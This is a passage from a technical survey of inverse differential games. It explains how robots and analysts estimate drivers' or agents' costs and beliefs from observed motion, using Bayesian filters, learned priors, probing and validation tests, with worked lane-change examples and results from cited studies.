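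Players may also react to only part of the state. For example, a driver might judge the distance to another car well but not its speed. Martirosyan and Cao (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Output-feedback Differential Games*, study linear-quadratic games in which each player sees only its own set of measurements. Their method starts from a game with known, stable equilibrium policies and changes the state costs step by step until the policies match the observed ones. Each player's value function must imply a best action that depends only on that player's measurements. A second version doesn't need a model of the dynamics, but it requires applying test inputs to the system and recording the results, which is feasible with a laboratory machine but hardly with cars driven by other people.

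### Random disturbances

Human movements vary even when people repeat the same task. Unlike measurement noise, this variation changes the state, so the players have to respond to it. *Inverse stochastic differential games* include such disturbances in the dynamics.

In a linear-quadratic game, additive Gaussian noise doesn't change the equilibrium policies. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* uses this fact to estimate the costs and the noise separately, for games with a fixed final time:

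1. At each moment, regress every player's actions on the states across repeated demonstrations. The slopes are the policies.
2. Put the policies into the equilibrium equations, which are then linear in each player's cost parameters, and solve them.
3. Subtract the motion predicted by the dynamics from the recorded motion. The variance of what remains gives the size of the noise.

The disturbances help with the first step. Without them, repeated runs from the same starting state would be identical, and the analyst couldn't estimate how the players respond to different states.

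The costs can pass the rank test for uniqueness only if each player's actions can directly change the state in every direction. The lane change meets this condition because it has only one state variable. A game between two cars with four state variables each does not, because each driver has only two actions with which to change eight variables.

In a simulation with two players, two state variables and 20 demonstrations, the researchers varied how many of the 500 time steps they used. They then compared trajectories from the estimated game with the original ones:

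| Time steps used | Error in mean state | Error in mean actions | Error in state variance | Error in action variance | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.2 |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 16.8 |

Each error is the maximum over time, averaged over ten repetitions. Average behaviour is easy to reproduce, but its variance is harder. The variance errors hardly improved beyond 100 time steps, and the researchers suggest that reducing them further would take more demonstrations. The recorded states and actions contained no measurement error, so the study doesn't show how well the method would distinguish a person's mistakes from camera error.

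Noise that grows with a player's own effort changes the policies. If a driver brakes less precisely when braking hard, the driver has an extra reason to brake gently. Günther and colleagues derive the equilibrium conditions for this case. The noise appears in the same place as the weight on effort in the formula for driver 1's best action, so an analyst who ignores the noise will misjudge the driver's preferences.

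In the lane change with no final time, suppose driver 1's action adds random noise of half its own size, so that the dynamics become

dx = −(a + b)dt + ½a dW,

where dW is the increment of a standard random walk in continuous time. If both drivers still open the gap at a rate equal to the shortfall, driver 1's costs must satisfy θ + r = 4 instead of 3. A driver who doesn't care about driver 2's effort then has a weight of 4 on the gap. An analyst who left out the noise would estimate 3, having mistaken caution about an imprecise action for a weaker dislike of tight gaps.

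Günther and colleagues also find the full set of costs that fit. In a two-player game with one state variable, they drew 1,000 acceptable sets of weights for each player and tried all million combinations. Every combination satisfied the equilibrium conditions for the same policies, up to rounding error. Their method assumes the analyst already knows how the noise depends on the state and the actions.

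## Estimating during the interaction and keeping track of uncertainty

Most of the methods so far use a record of the completed interaction. A robot in traffic has to estimate other drivers' costs during a manoeuvre, because its next move depends on them. It has seen only the beginning of the interaction and may have a fraction of a second to decide.

### Observing only the beginning

Treating the last observation as the end of the game distorts the estimates, as it did for the analyst who took the first interval of the lane change for the whole game. Peters and colleagues avoid this in an online version of their equilibrium-constrained method, which fits only the observations made so far but imposes the equilibrium equations on every step to the end of the game. The fitted trajectory therefore smooths the observations and predicts the rest of the game.

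In the lane change, the record of the first interval is 5 metres, 10 metres and a remaining shortfall of 4. The unseen second interval must satisfy x₂ = 4/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the weights. The first moves add up to 15, so

15 = S(x₁ + x₂) = 4S(2 + S)/(1 + S).

The only positive solution is S = 3, which gives x₂ = 1 and the true weights of 1 and 2. The analyst still has to guess how long the game will last, but overestimating causes little error here. Assuming three intervals instead of two changes the estimated weights only slightly, to 0.99 and 1.97, because the drivers would have little left to do in the third.

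Peters and colleagues tested the online method on their two vehicles that swap sides without colliding, in a game of 25 one-second steps. They gave it noisy observations of the first 5 to 15 steps, with 40 records for each length, and used it to predict the next ten. For comparison, they applied the residual method to the observed steps alone and then solved a new game to predict the rest. The online method predicted better from 5 steps than the residual method did from 15.

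In one record, vehicle 2 turned left early to stay clear of vehicle 1, which it would meet later. The online method accounted for that later encounter, so a modest penalty on closeness was enough to explain the turn. The residual method assumed the game ended after ten steps and could explain the turn only with an extremely large penalty. It then wrongly predicted that the vehicles would drive quickly away from each other.

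Traffic continues indefinitely, so a problem that included every past observation would eventually become too slow to solve. Peters and colleagues therefore use a moving window. In a simulation of five cars on a highway, they fitted the last 5 seconds of observations, predicted the next 10, then moved the window forward and repeated the fit. They reported no error figures for this demonstration. The window discards anything a driver revealed more than 5 seconds ago. The open-loop game also assumes that the drivers committed at the start of the window to a plan for all 15 seconds.

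### When two intentions fit equally well

Suppose a robot is driving toward an intersection and a car approaches from the opposite direction. The car's driver may go straight or turn left across the robot's path, and both intentions produce much the same motion until the turn begins. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* maps the likelihood of the observations for each possible destination and finds that it barely varies over a large area. A maximum-likelihood method still has to return one destination. In the simulated example, it estimated a point straight ahead of the car, so the robot drove on and could not avoid a collision when the car turned left.

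A Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to every value of the parameters:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The *prior* p(θ) is the robot's belief before it observes anything, and the *posterior* p(θ | y) is its belief afterwards. If half the drivers at this intersection turn left and the observations don't favour either intention, the posterior stays at half and half, and the robot has a reason to slow down.

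The formula is hard to use in a game because computing p(y | θ) for each θ requires solving for an equilibrium, and p(y) averages p(y | θ) over all possible parameters. The methods below approximate the posterior in different ways.

### Particle filters

A *particle filter* represents the belief as a collection of guesses, or particles, each with its own probability. When an observation arrives, the filter multiplies each guess's probability by the likelihood of the observation under that guess, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

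Suppose the robot drives car 1 in the lane change and has a weight of 1 on the gap, while driver 2's weight is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The robot plans for the middle value and opens 6.9 metres. Driver 2 knows both true weights and plays the equilibrium for them, so it opens 0, 6.9 or 10 metres depending on its weight, which leaves a shortfall of 12.1, 5.2 or 2.1 metres respectively. If the robot measures a shortfall of 3 metres, with a standard error of 2 metres, the probability that driver 2's weight is 0 falls almost to zero, and the probabilities of 1 and 2 become 38% and 62%.

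Particles can represent a belief of any shape, including one with several peaks, but each particle needs its own game solution. Peters estimated human behaviour with a particle filter in a 2020 master's thesis. Peters and colleagues later noted that this filter inferred only one parameter, and Peters had already pointed out in the thesis that the approach would be hard to scale to many.

An observer may also need to infer which equilibrium the agents are playing. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that knows the costs of two people crossing its path, but not on which side any two of the three will pass each other. Different choices of side can lead to different local equilibria. The robot uses a particle filter in which each particle starts a game solver from different initial strategies,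 and the filter compares the resulting predictions with the observed motion. The model allows the people to change equilibrium in response to the robot, but assumes that they always agree with each other on the equilibrium. In simulations, inferring the people's equilibrium improved the robot's predictions, and adopting it lowered everyone's costs.

### LUCIDGames and the single peak

LUCIDGames needs far fewer guesses because it assumes the belief is Gaussian, a bell curve described by a mean and a covariance. With q unknown parameters, its unscented Kalman filter solves games for 2q + 1 guesses, one at the mean and the rest in pairs on either side of it. In the lane change, suppose the belief about driver 2's weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After the 3-metre reading, a simple version of the filter that uses the guesses 0 and 2 would move the mean to 1.7 and cut the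 standard deviation to 0.37.

In simulated highway driving, Le Cleac'h and colleagues estimated each car's preferred speed, preferred lane and aggressiveness, meaning how little its driver minds being close to others. Over 12 seconds, the error fell by a factor of 100 for speed and 20 for lane, but only by half for aggressiveness. Errors in the predicted paths started at around 4 metres and within about a second were close to those of a predictor given the true objectives.

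Aggressiveness has no effect on behaviour while the cars are far apart, so the filter can't estimate it then. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because aggressiveness doesn't affect the predictions at that distance either. This is true for the paths the cars are already on, but a robot deciding whether to pull in close to another car would benefit from an estimate of that car's aggressiveness beforehand.

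The filter made 132 updates a second with two players and 11 with four, on a 16-core processor that solved the games in parallel. The standard deviations of the update times were larger than their means. To plan cautiously, the robot can predict a path for each of the filter's guesses and stay outside ellipses drawn around these paths. In one simulation, the robot slowed down while it was unclear whether a human driver would cut in front of it, and sped up once it was clear that the driver intended to yield.

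A single Gaussian can't represent two distinct possibilities. If half of all drivers have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2, the matching Gaussian peaks at 1, a weight that no driver has. Similarly, at the intersection, the average of the two destinations may not be on either road. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest extending their method to a mixture of Gaussians.

### Fast updates without solving a game

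The method in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) also keeps a Gaussian belief, but updates it without solving a game. It uses the HJB equation and the best-action condition of a feedback equilibrium, and treats any mismatch in them as Gaussian noise. Both are linear in the unknown weights, so each sample updates the belief through a few matrix operations and earlier samples don't need to be stored.

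In the lane change with no final time, driver 1's best action is a = Px, where P is the weight of the value function. Suppose the belief about P has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the mismatch has a standard deviation of 1. At a shortfall of 2, the expected action is 1, but the driver's actual action is 2. The update multiplies this difference by the gain

(0.25 · 2) / (0.25 · 2² + 1) = 0.25,

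so the mean rises to 0.75. The standard deviation falls to 0.35, and it would have done so whatever the driver did. Under this formula, the stated uncertainty shrinks even when a player behaves quite unlike the model. As in the residual method, errors in the recorded states can also bias the estimates.

Bianchin and colleagues tested the method in a simulated linear-quadratic game with four state variables. They used the first 30 samples, taken 0.01 seconds apart, to form a belief about player 1's costs. They then drew 10,000 sets of costs from this belief and simulated the next 6 seconds for each. The average predicted actions closely followed the true ones. They also computed an envelope around the simulated paths and proved, with 99% confidence, that a new path drawn from the same belief has at most a 5.31% probability of leaving the envelope.

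That guarantee covers paths drawn from the belief, so the real player could leave the envelope more often if the belief is wrong. The test made this less likely, because the prior came from the same distribution as the true costs. In a second simulation, with nonlinear dynamics, the uncertainty appropriately stayed high for states the system had not visited.

### Learning the belief from unlabelled interactions

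Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, solve the games in advance, while training a *variational autoencoder*. This consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, connected by a short list of hidden numbers z. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder takes 15 steps of observed motion, y, and returns a Gaussian distribution q(z | y).
2. The decoder converts a sample of z into game parameters, such as a driver's destination.
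3. A differentiable game solver computes the equilibrium for those parameters.
4. The training procedure compares the equilibrium with the observed motion and adjusts both networks.

The networks maximise

E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards equilibria that match the observations. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and keeps q(z | y) close to a standard Gaussian p(z).

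The training data don't need labels for where each driver was going. The solver uses the decoder's output as a destination, so the decoder can reproduce the motion only by producing suitable destinations. The decoder is nonlinear and can map different parts of one Gaussian to different destinations, so the resulting belief can have several peaks. Passing samples of the standard Gaussian through the decoder gives the prior, so the method learns the prior from the data.

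After training, the two networks can sample from the posterior without the solver. Training on 560 simulated interactions took 14 hours, but drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds. In a demonstration with four cars at an intersection, the method updated the posterior about 150 times a second.

A highway simulation tested whether the beliefs were suitably uncertain. The rear drivers' preferred speeds clustered around 6 and 14 metres per second. The belief about a rear driver's preferred speed was narrow and correct when the car in front was fast enough not to hold the driver up. When the front car blocked the driver, the belief stayed close to the prior, broad and with both peaks.

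### Safety and efficiency at the intersection

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) extends this method and compares six ways of planning in 1,500 simulated encounters between a robot car and another driver. The driver was equally likely to turn left or go straight, and the robot's starting position varied. Both cars solved a new game at every step. One planner knew the driver's true destination and served as a benchmark. An encounter counted as a collision if the cars came closer together than they ever did under the benchmark.

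| How the robot handles the unknown destination | Collisions when the driver turns left first | Collisions when the driver turns left after the robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises expected cost over the posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Plans for the most probable destination in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
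| Draws a destination from the prior and never updates it | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Judging from the percentages, the first column covers about 129 encounters and the second about 580, so 17.05% is 22 collisions. When the driver turned first, maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the observations. Starting its search from the learned prior barely helped, because the prior did not affect which destination counted as best.

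A robot that committed to the most probable destination had only one collision in the first column. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the prior with the observations, and planning for several destinations added a smaller benefit. That benefit was clearer when the robot arrived first. In that case, the planner that committed to one destination sometimes sped up at the same moment as the other driver, so that both had to brake, while the planner that minimised expected cost avoided this.

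When the driver turned first, both posterior-based planners kept the robot's costs low, so greater safety did not make it less efficient. When the driver went straight, the robot was most efficient if it committed to the most probable destination. Minimising expected cost made it overcautious in several encounters.

The comparison favoured the Bayesian planners because the training and test drivers chose destinations from the same distribution. Maximum likelihood estimation started from random points in a rectangle covering all possible destinations, with no information about which were common. A prior learned at one intersection could mislead a robot at another where fewer drivers turn left.

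### Adding camera images

When a car has just come into view, the robot has no record of its motion, but an image may already contain useful information. The 2026 version therefore adds images to the encoder's input. The researchers trained it on 700 interactions and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. In each of two tests, they ran 500 simulations with images and 500 without. The robot minimised expected cost in all of them.

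In the first test, every blue car turned left and every red car went straight, so a car's colour indicated which way it would go. When the driver turned first, using images reduced the collision rate from 1.57% to zero. When the driver went straight, using images spared the robot much unnecessary steering. The robot's costs were similar with and without images.

The second test used a weaker clue. One vehicle in five was a truck, and a height limit prevented trucks from turning left. Cars turned left half the time. With images, the robot recognised at once that a truck would go straight, whereas without them it kept steering away until the truck had passed. In encounters with left-turning cars, the collision rate was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without. These rates appear to correspond to one and three collisions in 173 encounters, which is too few to show a real difference.

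In both tests, the training data linked appearance to intention by design. The results show that the networks can use such a link, but on real roads it may be weaker or change. For instance, if the city removed the height limit, a robot trained on the old data would still predict with high confidence that trucks go straight.

### Acting on an estimate

In his dissertation, Peters develops *contingency games*, in which a robot plans around the time when it expects the other driver's intention to become clear. It makes one plan up to that time and a separate plan for each possible intention afterward. In driving simulations with up to three players, this approach was as safe as assuming the uncertainty would never be resolved, and more efficient.

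But a robot that acts on its estimates also changes the behaviour it is learning from. In the lane change, the robot guessed that driver 2's weight was 1 and opened 6.9 metres. Driver 2, whose true weight is 2, expected the robot to open 5 metres and so opened 10. The shortfall fell to 2.1 metres instead of 4. If the robot treats this record as an equilibrium, driver 2 seems to have made a large effort to reduce a small shortfall, and the equation for driver 2's first move gives a weight of 4.1.

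LUCIDGames avoids this error by calculating the robot's past move from the estimate the robot had at the time. It still assumes that the other drivers know everyone's true objectives, so that the robot doesn't have to "estimate the estimates", as Le Cleac'h and colleagues put it. They report that the method also works well when the other drivers have only noisy estimates.

The robot's mistake would be harder to correct if the other driver understood it. If driver 2 realised that the robot was planning for a weight of 1 and would open 6.9 metres, driver 2 could open 8.5 metres instead of 10. Under LUCIDGames' assumption, the robot would then estimate a weight of about 1.4, so driver 2's response to the low guess would partly support it. The intersection experiments don't test for this, because the simulated drivers solved their games with the true objectives.

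### Probing

The robot can also probe others, which means influencing their behavior to learn about them. This only works if they react to its actions, so research on probing often uses *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

Suppose one interval of the lane change remains, with a shortfall of 12 metres. The robot moves first and again has a weight of 1, while driver 2's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Driver 2 will then make up half of the remaining shortfall if that weight is 1 and two-thirds if it is 2.

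| Robot opens (m) | Driver 2 opens if the weight is 1 (m) | Driver 2 opens if the weight is 2 (m) | Difference (m) | Robot's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| −6 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 47 |

The first row has the lowest expected cost. Doing nothing makes the two kinds of driver slightly easier to tell apart. Closing the gap by 6 metres makes it much easier, but it greatly raises the robot's cost and forces driver 2 to make a large correction.

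In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the leader chooses the inputs that make the follower's predicted paths differ most across a fixed set of hypotheses. In simulations with small wheeled robots, the probabilities of the hypotheses converged faster than with random inputs.

In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader estimates unknown parameters in the follower's cost function by choosing the action with the most *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the expected response depends on the parameter compared with the noise. A second version also counts the leader's own costs, as in the last column of the table, and the paper proves that its estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true values as data accumulate.

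The follower may be learning about the leader at the same time. *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, an MIT thesis, designs agents that gather information while avoiding actions that lead to high uncertainty, and that consider how their actions affect other people's beliefs. In the lane change, a robot that closes the gap to see how driver 2 reacts might seem not to mind tight gaps, and driver 2 may respond to that impression in later intervals.

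## Testing whether the estimated costs explain the behaviour

An estimation method returns weights even when the players weren't minimising anything like the assumed costs. To find out whether the weights explain the behaviour, the analyst has to make predictions with them and see whether those predictions fail. A sensible order of tests is:

1. Solve the forward game with the estimated weights and measure the trajectory error, the distance between the result and the record.
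2. Predict behaviour that the fit did not use, such as play from other starting states.
3. Run the curvature test on each player's cost, because most solvers check only first-order conditions.
4. Repeat the fit with other features and other equilibrium concepts, and compare the predictions.
5. Restart the solver from different guesses to see whether the estimated game has other equilibria.

The second test works only if rival explanations predict different behaviour in the new situation. In the lane-change example, changing the starting shortfall only rescales the recorded behaviour, so introducing a new partner is a better test.

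The fourth test requires separate fits because the analyst has to choose the equilibrium concept before fitting. In *Think Deep and Fast* (2024), for example, the user specifies the type of equilibrium, such as Nash or Stackelberg. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) calls this choice a central challenge and considers *correlated equilibria*, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

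### Why a small residual proves little

The residual method never solves the forward game, so it doesn't include the first test. The residual is a poor substitute for that test, partly because the residual's size depends on how the analyst fixes the scale of the weights.

Suppose again that the analyst wrongly assumes the drivers care only about the final shortfall. With the weight on effort fixed at 1, least squares gives driver 1 a weight of 3 on the gap, as before. If the analyst instead fixes the weight on the gap at 1 and estimates the weight on effort, w, the equations are 5w = 1 and w = 1, and least squares gives w = 0.23. The table shows the length of driver 1's residual vector and the root-mean-square error over the two shortfalls and four moves.

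| Weight fixed at 1 | Driver 1's residual | Predicted shortfall (m) | Trajectory error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2.83 | 19, 10, 1 | 3.56 |
| Gap | 0.78 | 19, 9.9, 0.7 | 3.52 |

The residual falls by almost three quarters, but the prediction barely improves. The trajectory error is more useful than the residual. No non-negative weights on this feature bring that error below about 3.45 metres, so the analyst can reject the feature.

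Karg and colleagues call the residual *trustworthy* if the weights that minimise it also minimise the trajectory error. They prove that this requires three things. The equilibrium equations must be sufficient as well as necessary, the analyst must know features that can reproduce the behaviour exactly, and the method must exclude the all-zero solution. The second requirement is a problem when testing a model, because the analyst doesn't yet know whether its features are right.

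They illustrate this with a single controller that pushes an object along a line. The object starts at position 1, moving towards zero at speed 1, and the controller's cost over six seconds is the integral of

u² + 2x₁² + x₂²,

where u is the acceleration, x₁ the position and x₂ the speed. With all three features in the model, the residual and the trajectory error were both smallest at the true weight. When Karg and colleagues left out the position, the two errors were smallest at clearly different weights on speed. The positions and speeds predicted from the two estimates didn't even follow the same trend. No weight could have reproduced the true motion exactly, since a controller that cares only about speed and effort has no reason to aim for position zero. Random noise did less harm in this example. With the position restored and noise added to the states and actions, the two minima nearly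 coincided.

The first requirement failed in a second simulation, with two robots avoiding each other. The model had the correct features, but Karg and colleagues had rewritten the cost on the final position in a way that broke convexity, so a solution of the equations was no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium. The residual estimate had a residual of about 10⁻⁷, but its trajectory error was 2,800, although an error near zero was possible. Requiring large weights on the final position raised the residual to 0.0028 but cut the trajectory error to 12.6.

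### People steering simulated robots

Karg and colleagues then tested the model on people. Two participants each steered a simulated robot with a game controller and had five seconds to reach a target without hitting the other robot or the edge of the field. They could not talk to each other. Four pairs each completed ten practice trials and ten recorded trials. In 26 of the 40 recorded trials, both robots reached their targets without a collision.

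The model was an open-loop game with eight features per person, covering effort, distance from the target and closeness to the other robot. The researchers estimated the weights for each trial with the residual method and with a direct search for the weights that gave the smallest trajectory error. The direct search solved a game for every set of weights it tried.

In 19 of the 26 trials, the solver could not compute an equilibrium from the residual estimates. (This doesn't prove that none exists.) The paper lists the five best and five worst trials, ranked by the direct search's error. Here are five of them:

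| Trial | Residual | Trajectory error, residual method | Trajectory error, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, trial 14 | 23.6 | 353 | 250 |
| Pair 2, trial 15 | 30.3 | 1,200 | 258 |
| Pair 4, trial 16 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 270 |
| Pair 3, trial 13 | 322 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 602 |
| Pair 3, trial 20 | 18.5 | no equilibrium computed | 731 |

The last trial has the smallest residual of the ten listed, but its residual estimates did not produce a usable game, and even the direct search fitted the trial badly.

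The direct search took about 73 minutes per trial on average, compared with 0.55 seconds for the residual method. It also failed to reproduce how people controlled the robots. The error measure divides each signal's errors by the signal's largest recorded value and adds them up over time. In trial 15 of pair 2, the total error was 258, of which positions contributed only 64. If the researchers compared all 250 samples of a five-second trial, the average error was about 6% of the peak for positions and 19% for velocities. Data simulated from the model gave a total error of only about 13, so numerical inaccuracy can't explain the mismatch.

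The recorded velocities rose and fell several times on the way to the target, whereas the model assumes one smooth movement to a single goal. Karg and colleagues think that participants chose intermediate targets as they watched each other. One participant in pair 3 went around the other robot. The model also leaves out reaction times.

They conclude that the residual method cannot validate a game model of human behaviour, and that this particular model is not valid for human collision avoidance. They still consider its predicted positions good enough for planning a robot's path in most trials. They advise finding good features offline by direct search, and only then using the residual method for fast updates.

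The study rejects only the combination of one list of features with open-loop play, not game models in general. People who revise their targets while watching each other resemble feedback players, so a feedback game is an obvious alternative to test. The researchers fitted each trial separately and took its end time and final positions from the recorded data, so even the good position fits do not show that the model can predict new behaviour. The proofs cover only methods based on the minimum principle, though Karg and colleagues strongly suspect that the result holds for all residual methods.

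### Birds in a tunnel

*An Inverse Differential Game Approach to Modelling Bird Mid-Air Collision Avoidance Behaviours* (Molloy, Garden and colleagues, 2018) reports a much closer fit. The researchers used films of budgerigars flying towards each other in a tunnel 21.6 metres long and 1.4 metres wide. Seven of the 102 flights yielded suitable position data. The researchers fitted an open-loop game to each of the seven by minimising the trajectory error, and the root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

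However, the model was very flexible. It had 14 parameters for each bird, and the fit also estimated both birds' starting positions and velocities, for a total of 40 numbers per flight. Molloy and colleagues did not use the weights from one flight to predict another.

The estimates are also hard to interpret. The penalty for closeness was

α₁(α₂Δx² + α₃Δy² + α₄Δz²)^(−α₅),

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between the birds in each direction. In one flight, bird 2 flew straight ahead and took no avoiding action. Its estimated α₅ was 10⁻⁷, which makes the penalty almost constant whatever the distance. Yet this penalty made up 100% of bird 2's estimated cost. A feature's share of the total cost is therefore no guide to its influence on behaviour, which depends on how the cost changes with the player's actions.

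Schiffner, Perez and Srinivasan (2016) had already proposed a simpler explanation in *Strategies for Pre-Emptive Mid-Air Collision Avoidance in Budgerigars*. In their account, each bird veers to its right and changes its altitude relative to the other bird according to a preset preference. A bird that follows these rules doesn't need to anticipate the other's response. To compare the two accounts, researchers would have to fit both to some of the flights and test how well each predicts the rest.

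### Recorded traffic and short-sighted players

Most inverse game methods assume that players care equally about every moment of the game. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies player i's cost at step t by γᵢᵗ and estimates the discount factor γᵢ along with the other parameters. A player with γᵢ below 1 is short-sighted.

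Suppose driver 1 in the lane change counts the costs of the second interval at half their value. Driver 1's first move is then θ₁(x₁ + ½x₂). With the true weights of 1 and 2, the first move falls from 5 metres to 4.62 metres, and the second move is 1.03 metres. An analyst who assumes the driver cares equally about both intervals would estimate driver 1's weight as 0.90, and would mistake short-sightedness for a weaker dislike of tight gaps.

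Armstrong and colleagues tested their method on one recorded scene at an intersection in Aachen. Over about 6.5 seconds, two pedestrians crossed the road while a car waited to turn and another car waited behind it. They added artificial noise to the recording 2,500 times and fitted their model to each version. They compared this model, which estimates the discount factors, with one that fixed them all at 1. Estimating the discount factors reduced trajectory error by over 33% on average across this test and a simulated one with two delivery robots.

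The repetitions test sensitivity to noise, but they all come from the same four people. The model with discount factors also has more parameters to adjust, so some improvement in fit was likely. Even without added noise, it still had a trajectory error, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the model and real human decisions. They name open-loop play and overly simple costs as two likely causes.

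The open-loop assumption can make people look short-sighted. In the lane change, an open-loop game with the true weights reproduces the feedback record exactly if driver 1 multiplies the second interval's costs by ½ and driver 2 multiplies them by ¾. These factors have the same effect as the reaction terms. Pairing driver 1 with an indifferent driver 2 would distinguish feedback play from short-sightedness, because a feedback driver 1 would open 11.4 metres first and a short-sighted driver 1 would open 10.6 metres.

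Discount factors can also be hard to estimate precisely. In the delivery-robot simulation, their exact values barely affected the equilibrium as long as the two robots' factors were similar and above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the estimates towards 1.

In a third test, a simulated robot car turned left among three other cars while estimating their preferences and discount factors. It stayed more than 6 metres from every car in 50 runs. The test included no runs without discounting for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the discount factors made the robot safer.

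### When players are wrong about each other

The models so far assume that the players know one another's costs. In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil drop this assumption. They call the usual problem level-1 inference. In level-2 inference, the analyst estimates each agent's own cost and what that agent thinks the others' costs are. Each agent solves the game defined by its own cost and the costs it attributes to the others, then carries out its own part of the solution.

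Suppose driver 1 makes the robot's earlier mistake and thinks that driver 2's weight is 1 instead of 2. Driver 1 widens the gap by 6.91 metres and then 1.73, while driver 2, unaware of the mistake, widens it by 10 and then 2. If neither looks at the gap after the first interval, it ends up 1.6 metres wider than either wanted.

Each driver's two moves show which game that driver had in mind. The first move divided by the second is 2 + S, where S is the sum of the two drivers' weights in that game. Driver 1's ratio is 4, so S is 2. The final shortfall in driver 1's imagined game is 19/11 = 1.73 metres. Dividing driver 1's second move, also 1.73 metres, by this shortfall gives driver 1 a weight of 1, which leaves 1 for driver 2. Driver 2's ratio is 5, so S is 3, and the same calculation gives the correct weights of 1 for driver 1 and 2 for driver 2.

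A level-1 analyst has to explain all four moves with one pair of weights. The best fit is about 1.9 and 2.8, with a root-mean-square error of 0.56 metres. From this fit, the analyst would attribute a stronger dislike of tight gaps to both drivers, when the real cause was driver 1's mistake. The level-2 fit is exact, but this is weak evidence for the level-2 model because, with four unknowns, it would also fit many other records of four moves exactly.

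Mistaken beliefs can also go unnoticed. If one interval remains and the shortfall is 12 metres, the same two drivers open 4 and 6 metres. Weights of 2 and 3 fit these choices exactly under the assumption that neither driver is mistaken.

Khan and colleagues derive bounds on the level-1 error for linear-quadratic games. The KKT conditions then have the form Mz = c, where z contains the states, actions and multipliers, M depends on the costs, and c depends on the starting state. Let Mᵢ be the matrix for the game agent i has in mind, zᵢ its solution, and M\* the matrix for the true costs. The level-1 loss L is half the squared error in the actions, and it satisfies

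L ≤ ½ Σᵢ ( σₘₐₓ(Mᵢ − M\*) ‖zᵢ‖ / σₘᵢₙ(M\*) )²,

where σₘₐₓ and σₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest singular values. If everyone's beliefs are nearly right, the level-1 loss must be small.

The lower bound has a similar form:

L ≥ ½ Σᵢ ( ‖Eᵢ(Mᵢ − M̌)z‖ / σₘₐₓ(M̌) )².

Here M̌ is the inverse of the average of the matrices Mᵢ⁻¹, and Eᵢ selects the rows for agent i's actions. The printed bound is always zero, because the unknown costs affect only the rows of M for the states, which leaves Mᵢ and M̌ with identical action rows. The bound therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that disagreement between agents forces a level-1 error, and the one-interval example shows that disagreement need not cause any error.

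The simulations give better support for the method. In a two-player linear-quadratic game, level-1 inference got much worse as the players' beliefs diverged, while level-2 inference continued to work.

The main experiment simulated two cars side by side on a two-lane road. Both drivers wanted the top lane, where car 1 already was. The 64 simulations varied what each driver believed about which lane the other wanted. When the beliefs were correct, the cars changed lanes successfully. Large errors often led to deadlock, with the cars stuck alongside each other. In intermediate cases, the deadlock eventually ended.

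Khan and colleagues ran both kinds of inference on one of these intermediate cases. While the cars were stuck, both methods wrongly estimated that the drivers were aiming for the middle of the road. Level-2 inference also wrongly estimated that each driver thought the other was aiming there, which would explain the deadlock. Every estimate started from the middle of the road, so the data may have contained too little information to shift the estimates away from it. Khan and colleagues point out that the problem is nonconvex and can have several local solutions.

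When car 2 began to change lanes, the estimate of car 2's belief about car 1 quickly became correct. The estimate of car 1's belief also improved, enough to show that car 1 had expected car 2 to stay in the bottom lane. It stopped improving once the cars separated, because the belief no longer affected their behaviour. A traffic analyst could use this result afterwards, but a robot that needed to resolve the deadlock would have had the wrong explanation at the time. All the experiments were simulated, and the method treats beliefs as fixed within each 1.5-second window, though real drivers may revise theirs sooner.

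### More than one equilibrium

Even the right weights can predict the wrong behaviour if the estimated game has several equilibria. Two robots that want to swap places can both pass on the right or both pass on the left, and their costs may not favour either side. Karg and colleagues noticed such mirror-image solutions. They solved each game twice, starting the second time from a mirror image of the first solution, and scored whichever result was closer to the recorded behaviour.

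A test can accept the estimated costs if any equilibrium they produce matches the observed behaviour. This avoids rejecting correct weights because the solver found a different equilibrium, but it also makes the test easier to pass, since a game with many equilibria has more chances to match. Günther and colleagues compare the observed behaviour with one of the equilibria that the estimated costs produce. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the extreme case of all-zero payoffs, which fit any behaviour and so predict nothing. An analyst should therefore report how many equilibria the search found and how much they differ.

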